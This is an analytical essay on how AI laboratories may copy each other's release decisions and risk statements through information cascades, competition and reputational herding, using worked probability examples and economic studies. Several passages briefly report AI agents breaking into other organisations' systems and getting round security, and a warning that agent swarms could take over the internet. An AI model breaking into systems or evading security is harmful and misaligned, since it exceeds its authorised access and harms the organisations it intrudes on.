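One release by a rival is enough to make a laboratory release despite an alarm from its own test. When the first laboratory releases, the second infers that the first's test was clean. If the second's own test raises an alarm, the two results cancel, its risk estimate returns to 10%, and it releases. The third laboratory knows that the second would have released whatever its test showed, so it learns only from the first release and also releases despite an alarm.

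If the systems are in fact dangerous, there is a 20% chance that the first test is wrongly clean, which starts a release cascade immediately. There is a 64% chance that the first two tests both raise an alarm, after which everyone holds back. In the remaining 16% of cases an alarm is followed by a clean result, and the next laboratory is back at the starting position. The probability *x* that a release cascade eventually starts therefore satisfies

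*x* = 0.20 + 0.16*x*,

which gives about 24%. Nearly one time in four, then, every later laboratory releases a dangerous system, although four in five of their tests are warning them not to.

Laboratories would release dangerous systems much less often if they pooled their test results. Five laboratories that did so would release a dangerous system only if at least three of the five tests wrongly came back clean, which happens in about 6% of cases. With eleven laboratories, the figure would drop to about 1%, whereas the chance of a release cascade would stay at 24% however many laboratories joined. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of three decades of this research, reports a similar result for the standard model, in which both possibilities start out equally likely. People who can see only each other's actions gain less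 than half as much accuracy as they would from seeing each other's signals.

Copying is still better than ignoring rivals altogether if a single release could cause a disaster. If each of the five laboratories followed only its own test, the chance that at least one of them would release a dangerous system would be 67%. With copying, it is 36%, because two alarms at the start stop everyone else. Copying is worse if the harm grows with the number of laboratories that release, because it leads them to make the same mistake together.

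An outsider can easily read too much into a run of releases. If ten laboratories released in turn and each decision reflected an independent clean test, the odds of danger would be about one to nine million. In the example, the odds are still one to 36, as they were after the first release, because the other nine laboratories' decisions added no evidence.

### Cascades of restraint

The bottom row of the table shows the opposite cascade. After two laboratories have held back, a third with a clean test still estimates a 31% chance of danger, so it holds back too, as does every laboratory after it. If the systems are safe, this happens in about 5% of long sequences. The public would then go without a harmless and perhaps very useful system, and nobody would learn that it was harmless.

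Release cascades start more easily here only because of the laboratories' risk threshold. If they released only when their risk estimate was below 8%, one laboratory's decision to hold back would stop all the others, while a release cascade would need two releases to start. All the laboratories would then release a dangerous system in about 5% of cases and withhold a safe one in about 24%. The same tests can therefore lead to general release or general restraint across an industry, depending on how much risk its members will accept.

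Something like a restraint cascade may occur in medicine. In a study by Zhang, cited in the 2021 survey, patients waiting for a kidney transplant turned down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had turned them down. Each refusal looks like evidence that something is wrong with the kidney, but some patients may have known only that someone before them had refused it.

### Whose release carries information

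In the worked case, the laboratories have the same prior and the same tolerance for danger. Real developers differ in both, which changes what rivals can learn from their decisions. A leader whose prior is 2% instead of 10% would be at only 7.5% after an alarm, so he would release whatever his laboratory's test had found. Rivals who knew his prior would learn nothing from the release and would rely on their own tests. Rivals who mistakenly thought he shared their 10% prior would infer a clean test and follow him. If he went first, his release would then start a cascade every time, even when the system was dangerous. Similarly, if a laboratory is so worried that it would hold back even after a clean result, rivals learn nothing when it holds back.

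A release is most informative when the developer would have stopped after bad news. Such a developer may not be the first to move, since the least worried laboratory has the least reason to wait, which is a form of the winner's curse. If everyone knows which laboratories are cautious, differing priors can keep the rest from all copying one laboratory's decision. But a mixture of types can also hinder learning. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) studies people with different preferences who learn from each other's actions. Each type may settle into its own herd, or "confounded learning" may occur, in which each type goes on splitting between the two actions and no one can learn anything decisive from the record. A long history of some laboratories releasing and others holding back could be uninformative for this reason.

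Each laboratory has more reason to copy its rivals when their systems are more alike. If the danger in one laboratory's system is only partly correlated with the danger in another's, a clean test at one is weaker evidence about the other. With a correlation of one half in the worked case, a laboratory that sees a rival release and then gets an alarm of its own would put the chance of danger at about 21% and hold back its own release.

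Following the most expert laboratory can also reduce what everybody learns. In the standard model, if the best-informed person goes first, the second person ignores his own evidence even when the leader's is only slightly better, so everyone's choice rests on the leader's evidence alone. Later people would be better off if the leader were slightly worse informed than they were, because the second person would then use his own evidence. The survey notes that judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and that some US Navy courts still do something similar. An industry that wanted to learn from its members' decisions would likewise have its most respected laboratory decide later, although publishing the test results would be even better.

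### What breaks a cascade

Public information is the simplest remedy. In the worked case, if a published test as reliable as a private one raised an alarm, even after a hundred releases, the estimate would return to 10% and the next laboratory would again follow its own test. A published test that was right only 70% of the time would also be enough. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed in 1992 that cascades of this kind are generally this fragile, because new evidence has to outweigh only the few signals that started the cascade, however many people have since joined it.

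A few public signals can make a correct cascade more likely. In one model of cascades, with signals that are right 75% of the time, the chance of being in the correct cascade by the thousandth decision is 81%. It rises to 86% if an average of one signal becomes public over those thousand decisions, and to 98% if an average of ten do. Once a cascade has begun, everyone gains from new public information. But noisy information released before anyone has decided can leave some people worse off, because it may persuade the first people to disregard their own signals, and later people then learn less from their decisions.

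Observed outcomes can break a cascade too. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest the introduction of a new hybrid corn in a New Mexico village as a possible example. The corn yielded three times as much as the old variety, and the share of growers who planted it rose from none in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 it had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided it tasted worse. A release that visibly goes wrong would stop other laboratories in the same way. But if every laboratory holds back, there are no outcomes to observe, so a mistaken cascade of restraint can't be corrected this way. Outcomes help with release cascades only if the harm appears early and is small enough to survive.

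A wider choice of actions usually helps prevent cascades. In the models that *Information Cascades and Social Learning* reviews, people who can adjust their actions slightly with every change in their beliefs generally reveal their signals, so no cascade forms. A laboratory that published its estimate along with its release would come close to this, because others could work out its test result. Banerjee's main model is an exception. People choose from a continuous range, but only one exact point gives any reward, so copying someone who might have found it is better than choosing a point nearby.

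Adding one intermediate option can leave the group worse off. In one version of the model, the truth is either 0 or 1, each person picks a number, and their loss is the square of the distance between that number and the truth. If the only choices are 0 and 1, and signals are right 70% of the time, the first person follows her signal and has an expected loss of 0.3. If she can also choose 1/2, she does so whatever her signal, which reduces her expected loss to 0.25. Nobody learns anything from her choice, so everyone after her also picks 1/2. The group does much better with five options than with three. But when signals are right only 51% of the time, going from three options to 49 doesn't help.

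Restricted releases, in which a laboratory gives a model only to selected customers, may well be sensible. But if restricting a release is the cautious choice whatever the tests show, every laboratory may do it, and none will learn from the others' decisions. Laboratories would reveal more by varying their restrictions according to the test results.

Very strong private evidence also prevents cascades from lasting. In the worked case, a test result can multiply the odds by at most four, so no result is alarming enough to outweigh several inferred clean tests. Smith and Sørensen proved that people who learn from one another's actions eventually settle on the truth if signals are unbounded, meaning there is always some chance of a signal strong enough to outweigh any record of past actions. If signals are bounded, people may fail to settle on the truth.

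The survey gives two examples in which the signal is a score between 0 and 1, which we can treat as the result of a danger test. In the bounded example, even the highest score is only three times as probable if the system is dangerous as if it is safe. In the unbounded example, a score of 0.99 is 99 times as probable if the system is dangerous, and about 2% of dangerous systems score at least that high. In a long enough line of laboratories, one would then get a result so bad that it held back despite every earlier release, and its rivals could infer why. But the theorem guarantees only that this happens eventually, and there are only a handful of frontier laboratories, so 2% is not very reassuring.

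### What happens in experiments

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) tested the model on people. The experimenters chose one of two urns, and each participant privately saw a draw from it. The participants then took turns guessing aloud which urn it was, and earned money if they were right. When early guesses leaned one way, it was rational for later participants to follow them even if their own draw pointed the other way. Anderson and Holt report that rational cascades formed in most rounds where such an imbalance arose.

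Cascades can form without people reasoning as they do in the model. In *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, Huck and Oechssler (1999) tested whether people update rationally and found little support for it. The rule "follow your own signal" explained their participants' choices much better. In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, Weizsäcker (2010) pooled data from 13 experiments based on the model. When following others was the better choice, people earned barely more than they would have by choosing at random, because they gave their own signals too much weight.

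Some evidence points to copying rather than stubbornness. The survey cites a field experiment by Alevy, Haigh and List in which financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's mistaken choices instead of their own signals. It also describes music and software markets in which an item's popularity leads to more downloads. When several such music markets run separately, quite different songs become the most popular.

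These findings suggest that a single rival's release probably leads fewer AI laboratories to disregard their own warning signs than in the worked case. If leaders trust their own tests more than they should, others can also learn more from their decisions. However, the urn experiments differ greatly from model releases, because no participant lost money when someone else guessed first, whereas a laboratory can lose money if a rival releases first.

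### Releasing for fear of missing out

A laboratory may follow a rival's release even if it learns nothing from that release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that choose whether to deploy an AI system now or later. A safe system earns its owner a profit of 1 per period while that firm has the market to itself. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe in the period it is deployed, and the firm pays part of the damage, *L*. Deployment reveals whether a system is safe, and the firm can then withdraw an unsafe one. A firm that waits can run private tests, which never raise a false alarm but may miss a danger. If one firm deploys first and its system proves safe, it keeps a share *k* of the market, more than half, when the other enters.

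The firms learn from what happens after a deployment, whereas firms in the cascade model infer each other's test results from each other's decisions. Many AI systems derive from the same few underlying models, so the firms' risks may be correlated, and one firm's experience is then evidence about the other's system. For example, with a prior risk of 10%, a correlation of one half and a test that catches 80% of unsafe systems, a firm whose own test found nothing would put the risk at 2.2%. That estimate would fall to 1% if its rival's system then proved safe, and rise to almost 20% if the rival's system proved unsafe.

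The firms' decisions depend on how much the first to release gains. The table uses the paper's formulas to calculate each firm's expected profit in three invented cases, counting both periods equally. *L* is 10 in every case. In the top two rows, each system has a 10% chance of being unsafe, the firms' risks are independent, and tests catch every danger. In the bottom row, the chance is 12.5%, the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe, tests catch 80% of dangers, and the early firm keeps 60% of the market.

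| Case | Both wait | Both release early | Releases early alone | Waits while rival releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early firm keeps 60% | 0.495 | 0.445 | 0.476 | 0.414 |
| Early firm keeps 70% | 0.495 | 0.445 | 0.557 | 0.333 |
| Shared risk, weaker tests | 0.213 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.350 |

In the top row, both firms do best if both wait for their tests. A firm that expects its rival to wait will wait too, since waiting gives it 0.495 and releasing early gives it 0.476. But a firm that expects its rival to release early will do the same, since releasing early then gives it 0.445 and waiting gives it 0.414. Both firms waiting and both releasing early are therefore stable outcomes. Choi and colleagues call the second a race to the bottom driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out. To an outsider it would look like copying, although neither firm has become less worried about its system. If a firm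 that releases early keeps 70% of the market, each releases early whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up worse off than if both had waited.

Correlated risks make a race to the bottom more likely. The reward for being first depends on both systems turning out safe, because otherwise there is no rival to keep out. Correlation raises the chance that both will be safe. At a risk of 10%, the effect is small. The advantage of going first with a 60% share grows from 0.081 to 0.090 as the correlation rises from zero to one.

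In the bottom row, the firms wait for each other. Each would earn 0.35 by letting the rival release its system first, then following if nothing went wrong. Because both wait, each earns 0.213, less than the 0.25 they would get if both released early. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. It occurs in their model when tests are fairly weak, which makes a rival's experience worth waiting for, and when the risk is high enough that the firms don't both release but low enough that at least one should.

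"Insufficient" here means insufficient for the firms' joint profits. The public may still benefit from the delay, since firms pay for only part of the damage. The model implies that neither firm should release early if the harm to society is large enough, unless later benefits count for much more than present ones.

The model also assumes that a catastrophe happens promptly, is recognisable as one, and ends when the firm withdraws its system. These assumptions fit a faulty medical chatbot better than a loss of control over superintelligence. If a firm could not undo its release, finding out afterwards that the system was dangerous would not help it, and the main benefit of letting another firm go first would be lost. The fear of missing out would remain, because a firm can lose customers to a rival whether or not the eventual disaster is reversible.

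### Inference, competition or the same news

Some developers' safety rules depend partly on what rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out required safeguards for dangerous capabilities, allowed the company to relax them if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed a similar step, on the ground that Anthropic would add little risk if a rival was already creating a serious one.

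Clauses like these can produce copying without a cascade. A rival's release persuades the laboratory that holding back would no longer prevent much harm, without persuading it that its own system is safe. This could happen whether the laboratory's estimate was 10% or 64%, so even a leader who was sure of the danger might follow. The argument is reasonable if the rival's system can already do all the damage that the second one could. It is much weaker if each extra system adds to the danger, or if several laboratories are waiting for somebody else to lower the standard. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival would slow the decline in standards, provided that outsiders could check it.

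Similar releases don't show that developers are learning from each other. When Bikhchandani and colleagues looked for real examples of such learning in 1992, they preferred cases in which people decide in sequence, combine their own evidence with what others have done, see what others do more than what they say, and face no sanctions or outside rewards for doing the same as everyone else. AI laboratories fit the first two conditions fairly well. They fit the third only in part, because they also publish some test results. They fall far short of the fourth, because they can lose customers by releasing late.

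Developers' responses to a credible public alarm can help show whether they copy rivals' releases because of an information cascade or because of competition. A cascade rests on very little evidence, so one such alarm should make developers return to their own tests, and some should stop releasing. Competitive pressure to conform tends to grow as more firms join, and a modest alarm would not reduce it. If developers kept releasing after such an alarm, competition would be the more likely explanation, though they might also have private evidence that the alarm was false.

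Which rival a laboratory follows should also depend on why it follows. A laboratory that is learning about risk should respond most to a careful rival with a similar system, and hardly at all to a rival known to release everything. If it is competing for customers instead, it should respond most to whichever rival threatens its sales, whether or not that rival is careful.

Developers may also make similar release decisions because the same outside event affects them all. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the whole industry heard about it. Any laboratory that tightened its release rules in the following weeks might have done so even if no rival had. If so, the incident was a common shock, and the laboratories made similar decisions without copying one another. New hardware or a new training method can likewise lead several developers to finish models at about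 the same time.

Releases a few days apart are especially hard to interpret. A company can't build and test a frontier model in a week, so a rival's launch can at most explain why the company chose its release date, or why it released a finished model despite an unresolved safety concern. To show that the company inferred from the launch that the risk was lower, one would need its risk estimates from just before and just after. If the estimate didn't change, the company had another reason to release its model.

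## Public statements that follow other executives

Statements are much easier to copy than releases, because an executive can repeat a rival's warning within hours without building or testing anything. A speaker mainly risks his reputation for good judgement. Economists have shown that someone who cares about that reputation can have good reason to repeat the previous speaker's view, even when his own evidence contradicts it. They developed this theory for investment managers and economic forecasters, so applying it to the heads of AI laboratories is an inference.

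### Why the second speaker repeats the first

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, explained why managers may copy one another's investments and ignore what they privately know. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Able managers have informative evidence about the investment and less able managers have worthless evidence, but nobody, including the managers, knows who is able. Everyone later sees whether the investment was good, and the labour market judges each manager by that outcome and by both decisions. The managers care only about this judgement. Able managers tend to see the same evidence, even when it misleads them, while less able managers make unrelated mistakes.

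Suppose, with invented numbers, that two executives speak in turn about a danger that is as likely to be real as not. Half of all executives are able. The able ones all see the same evidence, which is right 80% of the time, and the others might as well toss a coin. The first executive warns of the danger, but the second has evidence that there is none. If the audience takes both at their word, it will later give the second executive these chances of being able:

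| Second executive | If the danger is real | If it is not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the warning | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Contradicts it | 13% | 53% | 33% |

The second executive now thinks the danger is 50% likely, because the two pieces of evidence cancel. He repeats the warning anyway, since this gives him an average reputation of 56% instead of 33%. Two able people never disagree in this example, so contradicting the first speaker proves that at least one of them isn't able. His reputation falls only from 50% to 46% if both executives are wrong, but much further if he alone is wrong. Saying what others say for this reason is called reputational herding. An audience that understands his motives will learn nothing from the second warning and leave its opinion of him at 50%, which is still better than 33%.

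Copying doesn't usually require this correlation between able people's evidence, as Ottaviani and Sørensen showed in their comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, ten years after Scharfstein and Stein concluded that it did. If the executives' evidence is independent and the initial probability of danger is exactly 50%, the second speaker is indifferent between repeating a warning and contradicting it. But if the initial probability is 60%, repeating the warning gives him a reputation of 48% and contradicting it 42%, because the warning is more likely to be right. Correlation strengthens this tendency. Even with independent evidence, such herding is certain to start eventually if the line of speakers is long enough.

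The model also assumes that the truth comes out and that somebody is left to judge. Extinction would leave nobody to admire the people who had warned of it, so an executive who cared only about his future reputation would ignore the "danger is real" column. In the other column, contradicting a warning gives him 53% and repeating it 46%, so he would contradict it. If the first speaker had been reassuring instead, a second speaker with alarming evidence would get 65% for repeating the reassurance and 13% for raising the alarm. On extinction, then, reputational herding should favour reassurance, which makes it a weaker explanation for why executives repeat one another's warnings. In practice, though, audiences judge leaders after each incident, and often by whether they sound sensible at the time.

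### How this differs from a cascade

In an informational cascade, people who copy a statement have changed their minds. In reputational herding, they may also learn something from the first speaker, but they repeat the statement even when they are not persuaded.

The second executive in the example would have put the danger at 35% on his own evidence, but hearing the warning raised his estimate to 50%. If a public warning is justified whenever the danger is above 40%, he should now warn, and he would do so even if nobody judged him, which is how copying works in a cascade. If a warning is justified only above 60%, he should keep quiet, but his reputation still gives him a reason to warn. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that either kind of herding can occur without the other.

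Anyone who treats a leader's statement as evidence needs to know whether he was persuaded or was only protecting his reputation. If he was persuaded, he will presumably act on his new belief when he decides how fast to build, but otherwise he may carry on as before.

### Shading a forecast, or standing apart

A forecaster can have a reason to slant his advice even when nobody has spoken before him. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies an expert who wants an audience to think he is well informed. The talk is "cheap" because a statement affects the expert only through what the audience infers about him.

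Suppose the public expects 10 serious AI break-ins next year, and an executive's private evidence points to 30. He trusts both figures equally, so his honest forecast is 20. If he announces 20, an audience that expects honesty will infer that his evidence pointed to 30. But he expects the true number to be about 20, which would make his evidence look poor. If he announces 15, the audience will infer that his evidence pointed to 20, the number he actually expects. So he shades his forecast towards what the public already believes.

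A clever audience will anticipate this, but it can't just add the missing amount back, because the executive would then shade his forecast further. In *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999), an expert in this situation can credibly send at most two different messages, which convey the direction of his evidence but not its strength. Wanting to look like a good forecaster therefore makes people forecast worse. The Economist once reported that a group of London dustmen had predicted the economy surprisingly well, presumably because they had no reputation as forecasters to protect.

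AI leaders describe risk with phrases such as "non-zero", "very low" and "pretty high", which look much like messages that give a direction but not a strength. The theory would explain why these phrases are so vague, but so would legal caution or not knowing how large the risk is.

A speaker can also gain by disagreeing with the others. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models a contest in which only the most accurate forecasters win, and they share the prize. Contestants exaggerate their private evidence because fewer rivals will share the credit if an unusual forecast comes true. For example, nine of ten executives might call a danger serious, and the tenth might think they are 70% likely to be right. If the audience divides its credit equally among everyone who turns out to be right, he gets 7% of the credit on average by agreeing with them and 30%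 by contradicting them, even though he thinks they are probably right.

Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2013), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, combined the two motives in one model. In it, forecasters are too cautious if reputation matters more to them, too bold if the contest does, and truthful only if the two balance exactly. Some evidence suggests that real forecasters are too bold, because in studies that Ottaviani and Sørensen cite, unusually high forecasts tended to be too high and unusually low ones too low, as the contest theory predicts. So one shouldn't assume that public experts mostly herd. An executive who contradicts everyone, like one who agrees with everyone, may not be saying what they believe.

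### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did Hinton and hundreds of other researchers and public figures, but Zuckerberg and LeCun did not.

The statement's format made it easy to agree. A signatory could only accept or refuse the whole sentence, which gave no probability or date, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign beside someone who put it at 50%. If the statement proved wrong, no signatory would be wrong alone. These conditions favor reputational herding, but the names appeared together, so outsiders can't tell who followed whom.

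Altman's earlier statements are evidence that he was not simply copying other executives. In a 2015 essay quoted by TimesLIVE, a South African news site, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That was stronger than what he said eight years later, and such claims were much less common among technology executives at the time.

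A common shock is a plausible explanation for the timing. ChatGPT had come out six months before, and the much more capable GPT-4 followed in March. Devenow and Welch (1996) suggest a similar explanation for cases where many investors buy the same stocks. The companies also had commercial reasons to look responsible while governments were starting to consider regulation. These explanations can all be true at once, and the statement itself provides little evidence for telling them apart.

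### What companies' filings show

Legal filings offer something closer to a measurement. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) collected 18,229 filings by 328 companies to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, along with 9,001 incidents in which AI caused harm. Registered companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements. Language models sorted the filings and incidents into the same 24 types of risk, and their labels closely matched a human coder's on the samples checked.

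To find out whether companies followed each other, the researchers recorded which types of risk each company disclosed in every quarter from 2016 to the third quarter of 2026. If companies learned from the first one to disclose a risk, the others should follow gradually. If they were responding to a common shock, they should all start disclosing the risk at about the same time, however early the first company did so.

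The results look much more like a response to a common shock than like companies following one another. Tesla disclosed two types of AI risk in February 2016, and Microsoft disclosed five others in August 2018, including discrimination and harm to employment. Few companies had followed by the end of 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, when none of Microsoft's five types appeared in the filings of more than 5% of companies. Disclosures of many types then rose together. The share of companies disclosing any harm from AI went from 13% at the end of 2022 to 46% two years later and 57% in the third quarter of 2026. Only one company had warned of AI's use in cyberattacks and weapons before 2023, but 45% did by the third quarter of 2026.

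Companies began to disclose a type of risk on 972 occasions, 94% of them in 2023 or later. Only 6% of these occasions came within a year of an incident of the same type at the same company. Of 1,049 incidents of a type the company had not yet disclosed, only 9% led it to disclose that type.

Still, the study does not rule out copying. Incidents of the same type at other companies preceded 98% of the 972 first disclosures. As Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge, such incidents are too frequent to show whether companies were learning from their peers or reacting to the same shock. The timing is also consistent with imitation. More than a quarter of the first disclosures came in the first quarter of 2024, which the researchers describe as the first season of annual reports after ChatGPT. But many companies had also filed annual reports in early 2023, a few months after its release, so by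 2024 they had had a year to read what others were writing. The study therefore provides strong evidence that companies did not follow the pioneers, but much weaker evidence that the latecomers did not follow each other.

The study is even weaker evidence about what executives say. Its sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because they were private companies. Lawyers draft filings with liability in mind, and a filing that names a type of risk doesn't give the probability of a catastrophe. Companies also usually revise their risk factors once a year or once a quarter, whereas an executive can answer a rival the same afternoon. The study does show that many companies can begin saying similar things at about the same time without following whoever said them first. A cluster of similar statements from laboratory leaders is therefore poor evidence of herding by itself.

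### Whether leaders went quiet in 2025

The claim that leaders played down the danger in 2025 is harder to establish. Altman's and Pichai's remarks that year sounded reassuring, but Amodei's 25% estimate and Musk's talk of a bad outcome also date from 2025. Showing a trend would take more than a few quotations. It would require counting each leader's statements over several years and allowing for the audience, since an executive will sound different to investors than at a safety conference. The share of company filings that disclosed some harm from AI, meanwhile, was higher in 2026 than at the end of 2024.

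If Altman and Pichai did soften their tone, reputational herding could explain it, because reassurance had become the safe thing to say. Commercial hopes could also explain it, as could a change of mind after several years without a disaster. The quotations alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### The essays of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis each published detailed proposals for regulating frontier AI, all within about five weeks of one another. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared the proposals. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also wanted a body that could set standards and restrict access to dangerous systems, with the United States taking the lead. None called for a broad crackdown on AI.

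Amodei, Hassabis and Altman modelled their proposals on different institutions. Amodei proposed a federal agency like the one that oversees American aviation, which would have the power from the start to block a release. Hassabis preferred an industry-funded body under federal supervision, like the one that polices American stockbrokers. Its reviews would be voluntary at first but could later become compulsory. Altman wanted an international forum led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries and companies, and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply.

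Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella publicly praised Hassabis's essay, the last of the three. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent".

Agreeing on direction but differing on details is roughly what one would expect from people who want to sound sensible and still get credit for an idea of their own, but equally from three people who had thought about the same problem. They could also have been reacting to the same events. Washington had just intervened twice to restrict or delay frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which gave every laboratory reason to say what kind of regulation it would accept. Altman had also previewed his views in April, so he probably did not take them from his rivals' summer essays. As for commercial positioning, critics told Axios that complicated rules would favour companies already large enough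 to comply with them.

The essays are weak evidence of how likely their authors thought a catastrophe was. Someone who puts the risk at 25% may favour testing before release, but so may someone who puts it at 1% and considers testing a small burden. Leaders can therefore converge on a policy without changing their estimates of the risk.

### September 2026

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September. According to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), he cautioned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. He proposed stronger testing with independent evaluation, coordination among the leading companies, and international cooperation. Altman agreed the same weekend. By 21 September most of the other prominent leaders had taken a position, and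 TimesLIVE collected their statements:

| Leader | Position |
|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | Agrees that "we need to pace the frontier"; promises independent evaluators with employee-like access |
| Musk, xAI | "Dario is right" |
| Hassabis, Google | The essay "points towards the right path forwards", with details to work out |
| Suleyman, Microsoft AI | Shares the focus on safety; objects to training Claude on ideas about its own consciousness |
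| Zuckerberg, Meta | Competition and liability already give each laboratory reason enough to act on its own |
| Huang, Nvidia | No new regulation; apply existing liability law first |
| Xu, Huawei | Chinese developers may not be advanced enough to see the risks, and should keep building |

Amodei's essay clearly influenced the timing of the endorsements, since Altman reposted it and Musk named its author. But their reasons for agreeing could predate it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed during the summer that their models had broken into other organisations' systems or got round their security, and two former Anthropic researchers had publicly warned of extinction only days before. Altman wrote that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks". If that is true, the incidents had largely persuaded him before the essay appeared, and it gave him an occasion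 to say so. But he would have had good reason to write the same thing if he were only following Amodei. Dated internal documents could settle the question if OpenAI published them.

Musk was probably not imitating the others, because he had already backed a call for a six-month halt in 2023. Hassabis's endorsement is closer to the theory's cautious expert, since it shows which way he leans but not how strongly. Altman went further than his reputation alone required. He said that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", though not stopped, and he committed OpenAI to outside evaluators and regular reports on unauthorised behaviour by its models. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI does these things, so the promise is more informative than three words of agreement. It is still weak evidence of how dangerous he thinks AI is, because matching a rival's commitment is also a way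 to avoid looking like the less responsible company.

The dissenters, Zuckerberg and Huang, had also played down the danger before September. They may enjoy standing apart, but they did not adopt these positions to contradict Amodei. President Trump rejected new guardrails too, and Huang said he agreed with him. Reputational herding depends on whose opinion a speaker cares about, and in September there were at least two audiences. If their views proved wrong, a laboratory head who wanted the respect of safety researchers could still point to Amodei's agreement, and a chip seller who wanted the goodwill of the White House could point to the president's.

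The split also roughly followed business models. In *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, Martindale (2026) found that Western frontier developers favoured outside governance, while supporters of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were far less keen. Commercial interests would produce this pattern, because a slowdown or a licensing system would cost these companies different amounts. Sincere belief could produce it too, since someone who thinks the danger is small has less reason to object to giving models away. The disagreement continued in November, when LeCun, a long-standing champion of open models, still considered the takeover risk overblown.

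One way to test for reputational herding is to compare what people say under their own names with what they say anonymously, as Marinovic and colleagues discuss for economic forecasters. If laboratory leaders gave similar estimates in both cases, concern for their reputations would explain little of what they say in public. But there are only a handful of these leaders, so anyone who follows the field could probably guess who had answered 25% and who had answered zero.

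## Opposite conclusions from the same safety evidence

Laboratory leaders would probably still give different estimates of catastrophe risk if they answered anonymously, because people can sincerely draw opposite conclusions from the same report. Psychologists have studied this for decades, but mostly with students and political questions, so applying their findings to AI leaders is an inference. The best recent test case is the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. It received enormous attention, and people in the industry still disagree about what it means.

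### The capital punishment experiment

For *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 48 undergraduates, some in favour of the death penalty and some against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with different laws. The experimenters varied which method produced which result, so each method supported deterrence for some students and contradicted it for others.

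In the experiment, students on both sides rated the study that agreed with them as more convincing and better conducted, although students on the other side were criticising the same method. This is called biased assimilation. Supporters of the death penalty also reported that the reading had left them more in favour of it, and opponents more against it. People usually remember this second finding, known as attitude polarization, but it has held up less well.

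Two experiments in Edwards and Smith's *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (1996) suggest how biased assimilation works. People spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and then judged them weaker. A reader can do this without misreading anything, because nearly every study has real flaws, and someone who looks for them only in unwelcome studies will miss them in the others.

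### How often views move apart

In *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies in which participants read essays on two controversial issues. Biased assimilation was substantial and was associated with the attitude changes participants reported. On capital punishment, participants again said they had become more extreme. But when the researchers measured attitudes before and after the reading, they found that the two sides had not moved apart.

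Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, distinguished two changes that look like polarization. They count a move from a moderate position to an extreme one as genuine polarization, whereas a move from a neutral position to a moderate one is closer to forming an opinion. They found that genuine polarization is infrequent. Their data also suggest that just thinking about the topic produces much of the change.

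AI leaders will probably judge reports they dislike more harshly, but they won't necessarily disagree more after reading them. A leader may say that an incident has only strengthened his view, but self-reports like this have shown polarization when before-and-after comparisons did not. Estimates recorded before and after the incident would be better evidence.

### How a biased reader becomes certain

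Even a modest bias can seriously distort a person's beliefs if it affects how they read every new result. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models a person who uses a series of signals to judge which of two hypotheses is true. Once he leans towards one, he sometimes misreads a signal against it as support. He is unaware of this and otherwise follows Bayes' rule.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader starts out thinking a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each test gives the right answer 60% of the time, but once he leans one way, he misreads a third of the results that point the other way. He sees what he takes to be six clean results, then four alarms. Because he counts two more clean results than alarms, he concludes that the system is 69% likely to be safe. But some of the clean results were probably alarms that he misread, while he read all four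 alarms correctly. An observer who knew about his bias would put the chance that the system is safe at only 45%. Rabin and Schrag show that the hypothesis favoured by someone with this bias can be more likely wrong than right.

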